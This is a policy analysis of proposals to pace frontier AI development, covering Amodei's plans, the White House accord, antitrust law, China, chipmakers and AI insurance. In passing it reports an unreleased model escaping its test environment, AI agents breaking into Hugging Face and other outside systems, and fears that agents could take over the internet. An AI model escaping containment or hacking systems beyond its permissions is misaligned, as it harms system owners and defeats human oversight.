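### The September plan

OpenAI then did slow down alone, at least briefly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment. OpenAI's later account dates a pause to September, so there may have been two. A company can evidently pause on its own for a short time, even if it can't keep the pause going for long.

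OpenAI may also have had less to lose from the pause than usual. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes a company so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. That month Sam Altman told staff about the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Chips that OpenAI didn't use for training could serve customers instead.

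On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason was that he had concluded AI was advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could use the time to study current models. The models of 2023, when others first proposed a pause, had been too weak to teach them much.

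Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The first step only adds checks, although inspectors would need similar access to enforce any limit. The second would restrain capabilities directly if companies carried it out. The third could do the same, but the essay leaves open what governments would agree to.

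*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the plan within hours. In June, Scientific American had published a prediction that Musk would never slow down. But supporting the plan was easy for these companies, since none of them had to accept a particular limit or date. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the plan from the start.

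### The White House accord

Two weeks later, President Trump rejected both slowing down and working with China. He told reporters on 26 September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared fears about AI to what he called the hoax of global warming and said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress. He also said of cooperation with China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

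Xi Jinping had just visited Washington, and the two governments had agreed to set up their incident channel. Trump's objection therefore seems to have been to anything that might narrow the American lead, and a joint limit on capabilities could easily do that.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

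The accord only adds checks. A board committee that received an alarming report could halt a training run, but the accord does not require it to. The accord is also voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

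Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Few groups can get the president and all their main competitors into the same meeting, but the companies that wanted a limit did not get one. Huang also signed, which is another sign that the accord demanded little.

Trump had softened his language slightly by November. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation but said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though EconoTimes notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

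### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The outline has five parts, which Parekh also sets out.

| Part of the law | What it would require | Effect on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment each time a frontier model enters training or internal use | Check |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a release or a training run | Limit, if a model fails |
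| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company, on the model of bank supervisors | Check |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve the next one | Limit |
| Capability thresholds | No training or use beyond a threshold without matching gains in safety and security | Limit |

Parekh thinks the testing rules and the thresholds together come close to a licence to train. They would give regulators both the reports they need and the power to make a company wait.

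The speed limit would delay companies by less than the full wait, because they could keep working with their older models. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a company needs 180 days to develop its next model with the help of the old one and 120 days with the help of the new one. During a 75-day wait it would complete about 42% of the work at the old speed. The remaining 58% would take 70 days at the new speed, for a total of 145 days instead of 120, a delay of 25 days. But if the job took only 30 days with the new model, the same wait would add about two months. The rule would therefore delay companies most when self-improvement was fastest, which is the case that worries Amodei most.

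Anthropic also announced steps it would take without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable. In the example with 120 days, the delay would be less than five days. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, moved more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

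These are real limits on capabilities, but they are short, and Amodei called them experiments rather than permanent commitments. According to Parekh, Amodei said that six weeks was a lot in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can take such steps without persuading any government, which scientists and testing institutes cannot do. It can end them just as easily, as Anthropic did with its 2023 promise.

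OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold.

OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The measure is simple and hard to argue about. However, after a model learns to predict text, developers also train it to carry out tasks, which can make it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. If the limit were a minimum perplexity, a company could probably comply while its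 agents became more dangerous.

The idea is in principle a limit on capabilities, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In the payoff table, an agreement without inspectors or a penalty leaves racing as the best choice for both companies. Amodei's outline addresses this by giving a government agency the power to stop a training run. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and are preparing AI legislation, but a bill would still need Trump's signature.

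### Are the companies protecting themselves?

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down if they wanted to, and to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) adds in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thought product liability should hold AI companies accountable, without a system of government approval. When Amodei published the November outline, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules or a regulator that serve its interests. Costly rules can protect large companies from new competitors, because start-ups can't afford the same lawyers and auditors.

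Dave Karpf makes a similar charge but wants the opposite remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but calls the September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Anthropic wanted the government to require testing and audits that the company already carried out. It was also winning the race, preparing to sell shares and talking about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf wants the government to regulate AI companies much more strictly without letting them design the rules.

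Karpf is most convincing on embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in the bank and the government can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by Anthropic has no such power. If the company pays evaluators as much as its own staff, they depend on it, and if it pays them less, many will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

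A statement published on 18 November went further and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers, at the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the promise it had dropped in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories. Some other signatories want AI development to speed up, so the group shares a distrust of Anthropic but does not agree on what should replace its plans.

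Amodei replies that a company can raise standards best when it is ahead, because rivals copy its safety practices to attract the same staff and customers. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the proposed law, and states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that only wanted protection from regulators and lawsuits would hardly ask for either. OpenAI replies that its pause came "at a real competitive cost".

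Whether a rule protects the leading company depends on its design. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure, a follower's scores 80, and both gain 5 points a month. A fixed ceiling at 110 would stop the leader after two months, and the follower would catch up four months later. A rule that halved both companies' speed would keep the follower 20 points behind for as long as the rule lasted. A leader that supports an equal slowdown might therefore be protecting its position, while one that supports a fixed ceiling is agreeing to give up its lead.

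Amodei's thresholds are somewhere in between. They would stop the leader first, but a company could pass them by showing that its safety had improved enough. Anthropic probably expects to be good at that. The charge of capture therefore has more force against the audits than against the limits. A rule can be useful even if the motive is commercial, as with the CFC limits that DuPont supported. A commercial motive mainly means that a company may change its position when its interests change.

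### Chip controls and cooperation with China

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic has argued for these controls for years. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security for the company, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

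Chip controls and a slowdown can support each other. If Chinese companies are far behind, American companies can slow down for longer without losing their lead. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A two-month pause would use up between a sixth and a third of a lead that long. Chip controls could allow a longer pause by extending the lead, and some in Washington might refuse any slowdown without them.

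The same package looks different from Beijing, because China would have to accept a limit on its models while another country kept it from buying the best chips, and it would get only greater safety in return. The American government could offer to relax its export controls in exchange for a verified limit, but Amodei's plan rules out that offer by keeping the controls in place. The Decoder made a related criticism of an essay Amodei published in June, describing its plan for an alliance of democracies behind export controls as Cold War logic.

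Chinese state media gave hostile interpretations of the calls to slow AI. The experts Qi quotes said that Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who didn't both wanted to contain China. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) noted that the companies were still expanding their computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares, and concluded that they wanted to keep their dominance of the market. This is propaganda as well as analysis, but much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own publications.

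Anthropic also has little contact with Chinese business that could counter this suspicion. It doesn't offer its models in China, and since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. OpenAI and Google don't offer their main AI models in China either.

### What Chinese companies would gain or lose

Chinese frontier companies are close enough to the lead to want to catch up. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open model to date, and promised performance near that of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Fortune's *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026). Such a company has little reason to accept an equal slowdown, which would preserve the American lead. It has more reason to accept a fixed ceiling, which would give it time to catch up while American companies waited.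 American officials would dislike the ceiling for the same reason.

Open models make it harder for companies to agree to limits. The Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) let anyone download many of their models, which helps them win users from better-known American competitors. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it if it proves dangerous, but no company can recall downloaded copies. Regulators would therefore have good reason to apply a release limit more strictly to open models, which would affect Chinese companies most. If Chinese companies stayed outside the agreement, customers of slowed American companies could switch to a free Chinese model.

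The Chinese AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax also have public shareholders, since both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Investors in a company that is behind mostly pay for the chance that it will catch up, so its managers would find it especially hard to explain a voluntary delay.

But these companies have less freedom to decide than American ones. Chinese officials can hold back a model before release, help a company get chips or make business very difficult for it. Chinese companies are therefore unlikely to campaign for a limit the government opposes, but they would probably obey quickly if the government agreed to one. A Chinese company that expected this could support a limit in private without much risk.

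Little is known about what the leaders of Chinese frontier companies think of the American proposals. CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) profiled the founders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, but none of them is known to have taken a public position on the proposals. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the Beijing red lines in 2024, before his company had public shareholders and before American companies called for pacing. He may still agree with the red lines, but no leader of a Chinese frontier company has publicly joined Amodei or Altman in calling for pacing.

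State advisers have been clearer. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Gao would presumably accept a lot of shared safety work on those terms, but not a general slowdown. Gao doesn't run a frontier company, but managers of Chinese companies would need a good reason to contradict such a senior adviser in public.

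### Chipmakers and investors

Nvidia has the simplest commercial reason to oppose restraint, because frontier companies buy its chips to train and run stronger models. In September Amodei suggested pacing AI either by limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or by blocking models that crossed a capability threshold without matching safety measures. By November he preferred thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, points out that the choice matters to Nvidia, because a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips and thresholds would not.

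The choice might weaken Nvidia's opposition, but it won't remove the dispute over China. Huang and Amodei have disagreed about China and open models all year, and tighter export controls would close a large market to Nvidia. An agreement that relaxed the controls in return for a Chinese limit could let Nvidia sell more chips. It is probably the only kind of restraint Nvidia would have a strong reason to support.

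A long slowdown could be very expensive for frontier companies because investors have put so much money into them. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the same week, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Companies can justify such valuations only if they eventually sell much more than they do now, and most investors expect that to require much better models.

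Shorter delays may not trouble investors much. On the day Anthropic announced its waiting period and postponed training, its shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the prospect of a law favouring the leading company. Altman was, or wanted to seem, more worried about public shareholders. He said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Delaying the sale avoids some pressure from the stock market, but a company that needs $30 billion from private investors still has to promise them growth.

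### The antitrust problem

American AI companies might break the law by agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another not to release a stronger model before June, a court could see this as three competitors depriving their customers of a better product. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for the most serious violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

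Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because it said low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting guilt and agreed not to restrain one another's work on it. A pact between AI companies would have a much better purpose, but the companies' lawyers would have to explain why it was different from these cases.

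Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Critics suspect that safety is an excuse. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative American website The Patriot Post, opens by demanding that the companies stop asking to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". A pact that limited supply could raise prices and profits, as Europe's steel quotas did, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much of the delay was for safety.

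The companies can still do a lot within the law. Each can slow down on its own, and all can usually adopt the same testing standard if it doesn't fix prices or output. A company could also announce that it would pause if its competitors did, although a regulator might treat this as an invitation to collude. American courts allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict them all, so the companies could campaign together for Amodei's outline without making a pact.

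Congress could also exempt a pacing agreement from antitrust law. The president already has a narrower power under the Defense Production Act. He can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust claims. To use this power for a pacing agreement, Trump would first have to decide that slowing frontier AI development would make the United States safer.

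## Insurers and reinsurers

A frontier AI company that wants insurance has to accept an insurer's terms, which the insurer can set without waiting for Congress. The insurer can charge careful clients less and inspect them while the policy runs. It can also require precautions before it sells a policy, as cyber insurers now often do with two-factor authentication. It can refuse to sell a policy, or refuse to pay a claim if the client broke the terms.

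Withholding insurance can stop a trade. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured tankers, so shipowners stopped taking Iranian cargoes and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

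Insurers also try to prevent accidents, because they pay out less when fewer things go wrong. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most states and cities have since turned its model codes into law. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces after employers became liable for injuries at work in the 1910s. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better technology also helped.

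### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance can make people careless because someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout reviewed the research and found that insurance can still reduce harm, mainly when the client had too little reason to be careful in the first place.

Suppose a fireproof roof costs a homeowner $1,000 and prevents an average of $600 in damage to the house and $900 in damage to the neighbours' houses. The homeowner would lose $400 by buying it. An insurer that covers the whole street would save $1,500, so it would gain even if it paid for the roof itself.

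Trout thinks frontier companies are in the homeowner's position. They are racing one another, and each can use the others' safety research without paying for it. A serious accident at one company could turn the public against all of them, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident turned it against nuclear power. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so victims or taxpayers would bear the rest of a very large loss. The company that races hardest probably underestimates the danger the most. An insurer that covered several of these companies would have a reason to pay for safety research they all need.

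Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, although the research came before the job. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two American academics, are much more pessimistic. They found that cyber insurers competed on price, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably paid for more attacks. Trout concedes that some insurers found lawyers a better investment than safety. After a cyberattack, the lawyers sometimes kept investigators from sharing their findings with the client, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. Both sides agree that insurance won't improve AI safety much unless lawmakers push it in that direction.

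### What insurers have done about AI

So far, insurers have mostly prepared to leave. Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because nothing in them said otherwise, an arrangement that lawyers call "silent AI", as Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made three optional exclusions available:

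- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate part of the policy, which deals with a company's products and completed work.

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces these forms' definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create content such as text, images or code. That includes practically every frontier model.

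Dozens of insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a client could lose its cover because the opposing lawyer alleged that a chatbot was used.

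The approvals show what insurers may do at the next renewal but give little indication of how many businesses have lost cover. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the three standard forms, didn't know in July how many insurers had adopted them (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Insurers that exclude too much may also lose customers. In October John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

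Most cyber policies assume that a person attacks a computer system. After the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, insurers had to ask whether an agent acting on its own counts as an attacker. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording by late August. The Insurance Services Office had already begun drafting exclusions for agents.

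Businesses that use AI can buy specialist cover instead. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold a policy that pays out if an AI system performs below an agreed level. AIUC covers clients for up to $50 million if their AI agents meet its safety standard, which outsiders check every quarter. This is the bargain Trout hopes for, in which the client accepts inspection to get cover. But AIUC's checks mostly concern how a business has set up its agents, and have little effect on how OpenAI or Anthropic trains the underlying model.

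These businesses need cover partly because developers pass risk on to them. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except in claims over intellectual property. A customer that paid $200,000 and lost $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI.

### What frontier companies can buy

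OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure, but its insurance didn't fully cover the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*.

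Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can help its parent set money aside, but it can't restrain the parent because the parent owns it.

The low limits matter because an insurer cares only about the losses it would have to pay. Suppose a frontier company has a $300 million policy, the same limit as OpenAI's reported cover. The other numbers in this example are invented. The company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $300 billion catastrophe, so the average cost to the world is $300 million a year. The insurer would pay only the first $300 million of the damage, so its average cost is $300,000 a year. The company also has a 5% chance each year of a data leak that would cost $200 million. The policy covers all of that loss, so data leaks cost the insurer an average of $10 million a year.

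| Safety measure | Average yearly saving for everyone | Average yearly saving for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the catastrophe | $150 million | $150,000 |
| Cut the chance of the leak from 5% to 4% | $2 million | $2 million |

The insurer saves 13 times as much from the second measure, although the first is worth 75 times as much to everyone combined. If halving the chance of the catastrophe costs $20 million a year, the insurer has almost no financial reason to insist on it, because it would owe the same $300 million whether the damage came to $1 billion or $300 billion.

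An insurer might still prevent some catastrophes unintentionally. Better containment of AI agents would stop small break-ins, which the insurer would have to pay for, and perhaps also large ones, which it mostly wouldn't have to pay for.

### Why insurers leave when losses come together

Insurers would have a larger stake if they sold larger policies, but they are reluctant to do that for AI, partly because one faulty model could harm thousands of clients at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer sells $10 million policies to 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance each year of losing the full amount. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. More than twenty would be very unusual, so $200 million in premiums and reserves is nearly always enough.

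If all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that the model fails everywhere, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But in a year when the model fails, the insurer owes $10 billion. If investors want 5% a year for putting that much money at risk, the insurer has to charge more than five times as much as before.

Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who calls this a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Inspecting the 1,000 businesses wouldn't reduce the risk much, because they didn't train the model and can't examine it. An insurer can remove the risk from its books by adding an exclusion paragraph to the contract. Chubb has agreed to cover certain AI incidents, but its policy excludes any event that could hit many clients at once.

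Insurers also know too little about the models. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that developers' restrictions on access to some of their strongest models left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI failed three of the nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Two of the problems were the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' limited view of how their clients use AI.

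Trout concludes, more hopefully, that an insurer with a lot to lose can protect itself only by studying the danger, inspecting the client and demanding safeguards, because pooling works badly for rare catastrophes. That is plausible if the insurer covers the developer, where the danger starts, but something must also keep the insurer from excluding the risk.

### How insurers came to inspect nuclear plants

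In the 1950s private insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a possible nuclear accident, and American companies wouldn't build commercial reactors without protection from ruinous claims. Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957. It required operators of large plants to buy all the private liability cover available, which was $60 million. It also promised another $500 million of public money and capped total liability at $560 million.

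Congress later replaced most of the public money with industry money. Each plant site now carries about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to decide what further compensation victims need.

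Insurers shared the risk through pools. American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public on behalf of several insurance companies, while Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that belongs to the plants' owners, covers damage to the plants. The pools' engineers inspect plants, and they seem to have understood the danger early. By the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, which Trout says was roughly right. A government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years.

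The plants' owners also police one another. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates each plant and tells the heads of the other companies the results. The mutual requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. In 1988 the institute's criticism of the managers of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators had slept on duty, helped force out the president of the company that owned it.

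Critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%. Trout gives insurers part of the credit, but it's hard to say how much they deserve, because a federal regulator with the power to shut plants was also inspecting them.

CSIS doubts that the nuclear insurance model would transfer easily to AI. The United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, while businesses have built AI models into millions of different processes. This is a good objection to pooled insurance for every use of AI, but a weaker one to pooled insurance for the companies that train frontier models. There are fewer of these companies than reactors, and they train in a small number of very large data centres.

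An AI version could look similar. In July 2026 AIUC published a report with co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI that suggested about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. If four companies shared a $20 billion fund equally, each could owe $5 billion for an accident at one of the others, which would give it a strong reason to want inspectors in its rivals' laboratories.

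Trout would like the frontier AI companies to form a mutual insurer, which could also help with their antitrust problem. The McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945 protects the business of insurance from much of federal antitrust law, though not from boycott claims. The companies could probably agree on safety conditions through a mutual with less antitrust risk than on their own. A court might be less tolerant if the mutual told all its members to delay their next models.

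### Laws that would give insurers power

A frontier company that dislikes an insurer's conditions can go without cover. Bengio has called on governments to prevent this by making liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, as it is for nuclear plants. If a law barred companies from training frontier models without, say, $20 billion of outside cover, insurers could stop a training run by refusing to sell it. They would lose this power if the law let companies insure themselves through captives, or if it applied only to released models and so exempted training and internal use.

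Strict liability would also help, because insurers would then save money mainly by preventing harm. A victim would only have to prove that the AI caused the harm. At present a victim generally has to prove that the AI company was negligent, so the company's insurer can save money by hiring good lawyers or keeping damaging evidence out of court. Lawmakers have made little progress towards strict liability. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have clarified developers' liability for certain catastrophes.

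Insurers would also need to know more about what their clients are doing. CSIS recommends licensed outside verifiers, and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would require large frontier companies to hire them. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS report. Verifiers would only add checks unless an insurer or a regulator required their approval for training.

Compulsory cover has a serious weakness. If insurers can't supply $20 billion, the law effectively bans training, and a government that wants AI development to continue will look for a way around it. After the attacks of September 2001 cost insurers about $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism. Banks wouldn't lend to large building projects without that cover, so in 2002 Congress agreed to pay part of any future losses. Britain had done much the same in 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers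 out of the market. CSIS wants Congress to prepare similar support for AI, partly so that a lack of insurance doesn't slow adoption.

In each of these cases, insurers' refusal threatened something the government wanted, and the government took over some of the risk. The refusal to insure Iranian oil lasted because governments had asked for it. An insurer could therefore help a government enforce a limit on AI capabilities, but it probably couldn't keep one in place against the government's wishes.

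### Do reinsurers have a hold on Chinese developers?

Reinsurers insure other insurers against very large losses. The biggest operate worldwide, so if a few of them excluded AI, insurers in many countries would soon have to do the same or keep the risk themselves. Munich Re and Swiss Re both do business in China, which gives reinsurers better reach than most American employees or safety testers.

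Foreign reinsurers don't appear to have much leverage in China. No Chinese frontier AI company is publicly known to depend on foreign reinsurance for the risks of its models. Chinese developers face fewer large lawsuits than American ones, so they need less liability cover. If a foreign reinsurer did demand slower development, the state-controlled China Re could take its place, and Beijing would probably treat the demand as another form of export control.

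The Chinese government is using insurance to speed up the spread of AI. In March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines for insuring science and technology, with AI among the priorities. They asked insurers to act as "an economic shock absorber" and planned national reserves to support the policies. The state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China already has a pilot policy for claims that AI-generated content infringed copyright or damaged someone's reputation. Premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7% for the whole industry. Chinese officials could tell these insurers to demand safer models, but they could also order developers directly to make their models safer.

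### Would safer AI be slower AI?

Companies can usually operate more safely without slowing down. American nuclear plants each produced more electricity as they became safer, and insurers' crash tests made cars safer without limiting how many manufacturers could build. If an insurer required a frontier AI company to improve its containment, monitor its agents and keep better records, accidents would be less likely, and the company could still train its next model almost as soon as before.

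Some insurance conditions would cause delay. Anthropic says in its filing that it may postpone or cancel a release if its tests show that a model needs more work, and that this could hurt its competitive position. An insurer could turn that choice into a condition by withholding cover until a model passed an outside test. If the condition applied before training or internal use, it would limit capabilities for as long as the model kept failing.

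Premiums could also slow AI, because insurers charge more when a client does more of something risky. Trout thinks even crude pricing of this kind could slow the industry, but with today's policies the effect would be very small. If an insurer charged 10% of a $300 million limit, the premium would be $30 million, about 0.2% of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. With $20 billion of compulsory cover at 5%, it would be $1 billion a year. If the premium rose with the number of chips a company used to make its models more capable, it would work like a tax on that research.

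The exclusions might slow AI by accident. CSIS argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as one they can't do, so they may buy less AI, leaving developers with less money for training. But a frontier company with fewer customers would also have spare chips that it could use for training.

Insurers have one reason of their own to want slower AI progress. They set prices by assuming that past losses predict future ones, which works badly when the technology changes every few months. If AI advanced more slowly, they could price its risks better and sell more policies. But they also have a lot to gain from AI's growth, since every business that adopts it may need new cover. And an insurer that can't price AI because it changes too fast can exclude it at the next renewal, which is much easier than persuading two governments to slow it down.
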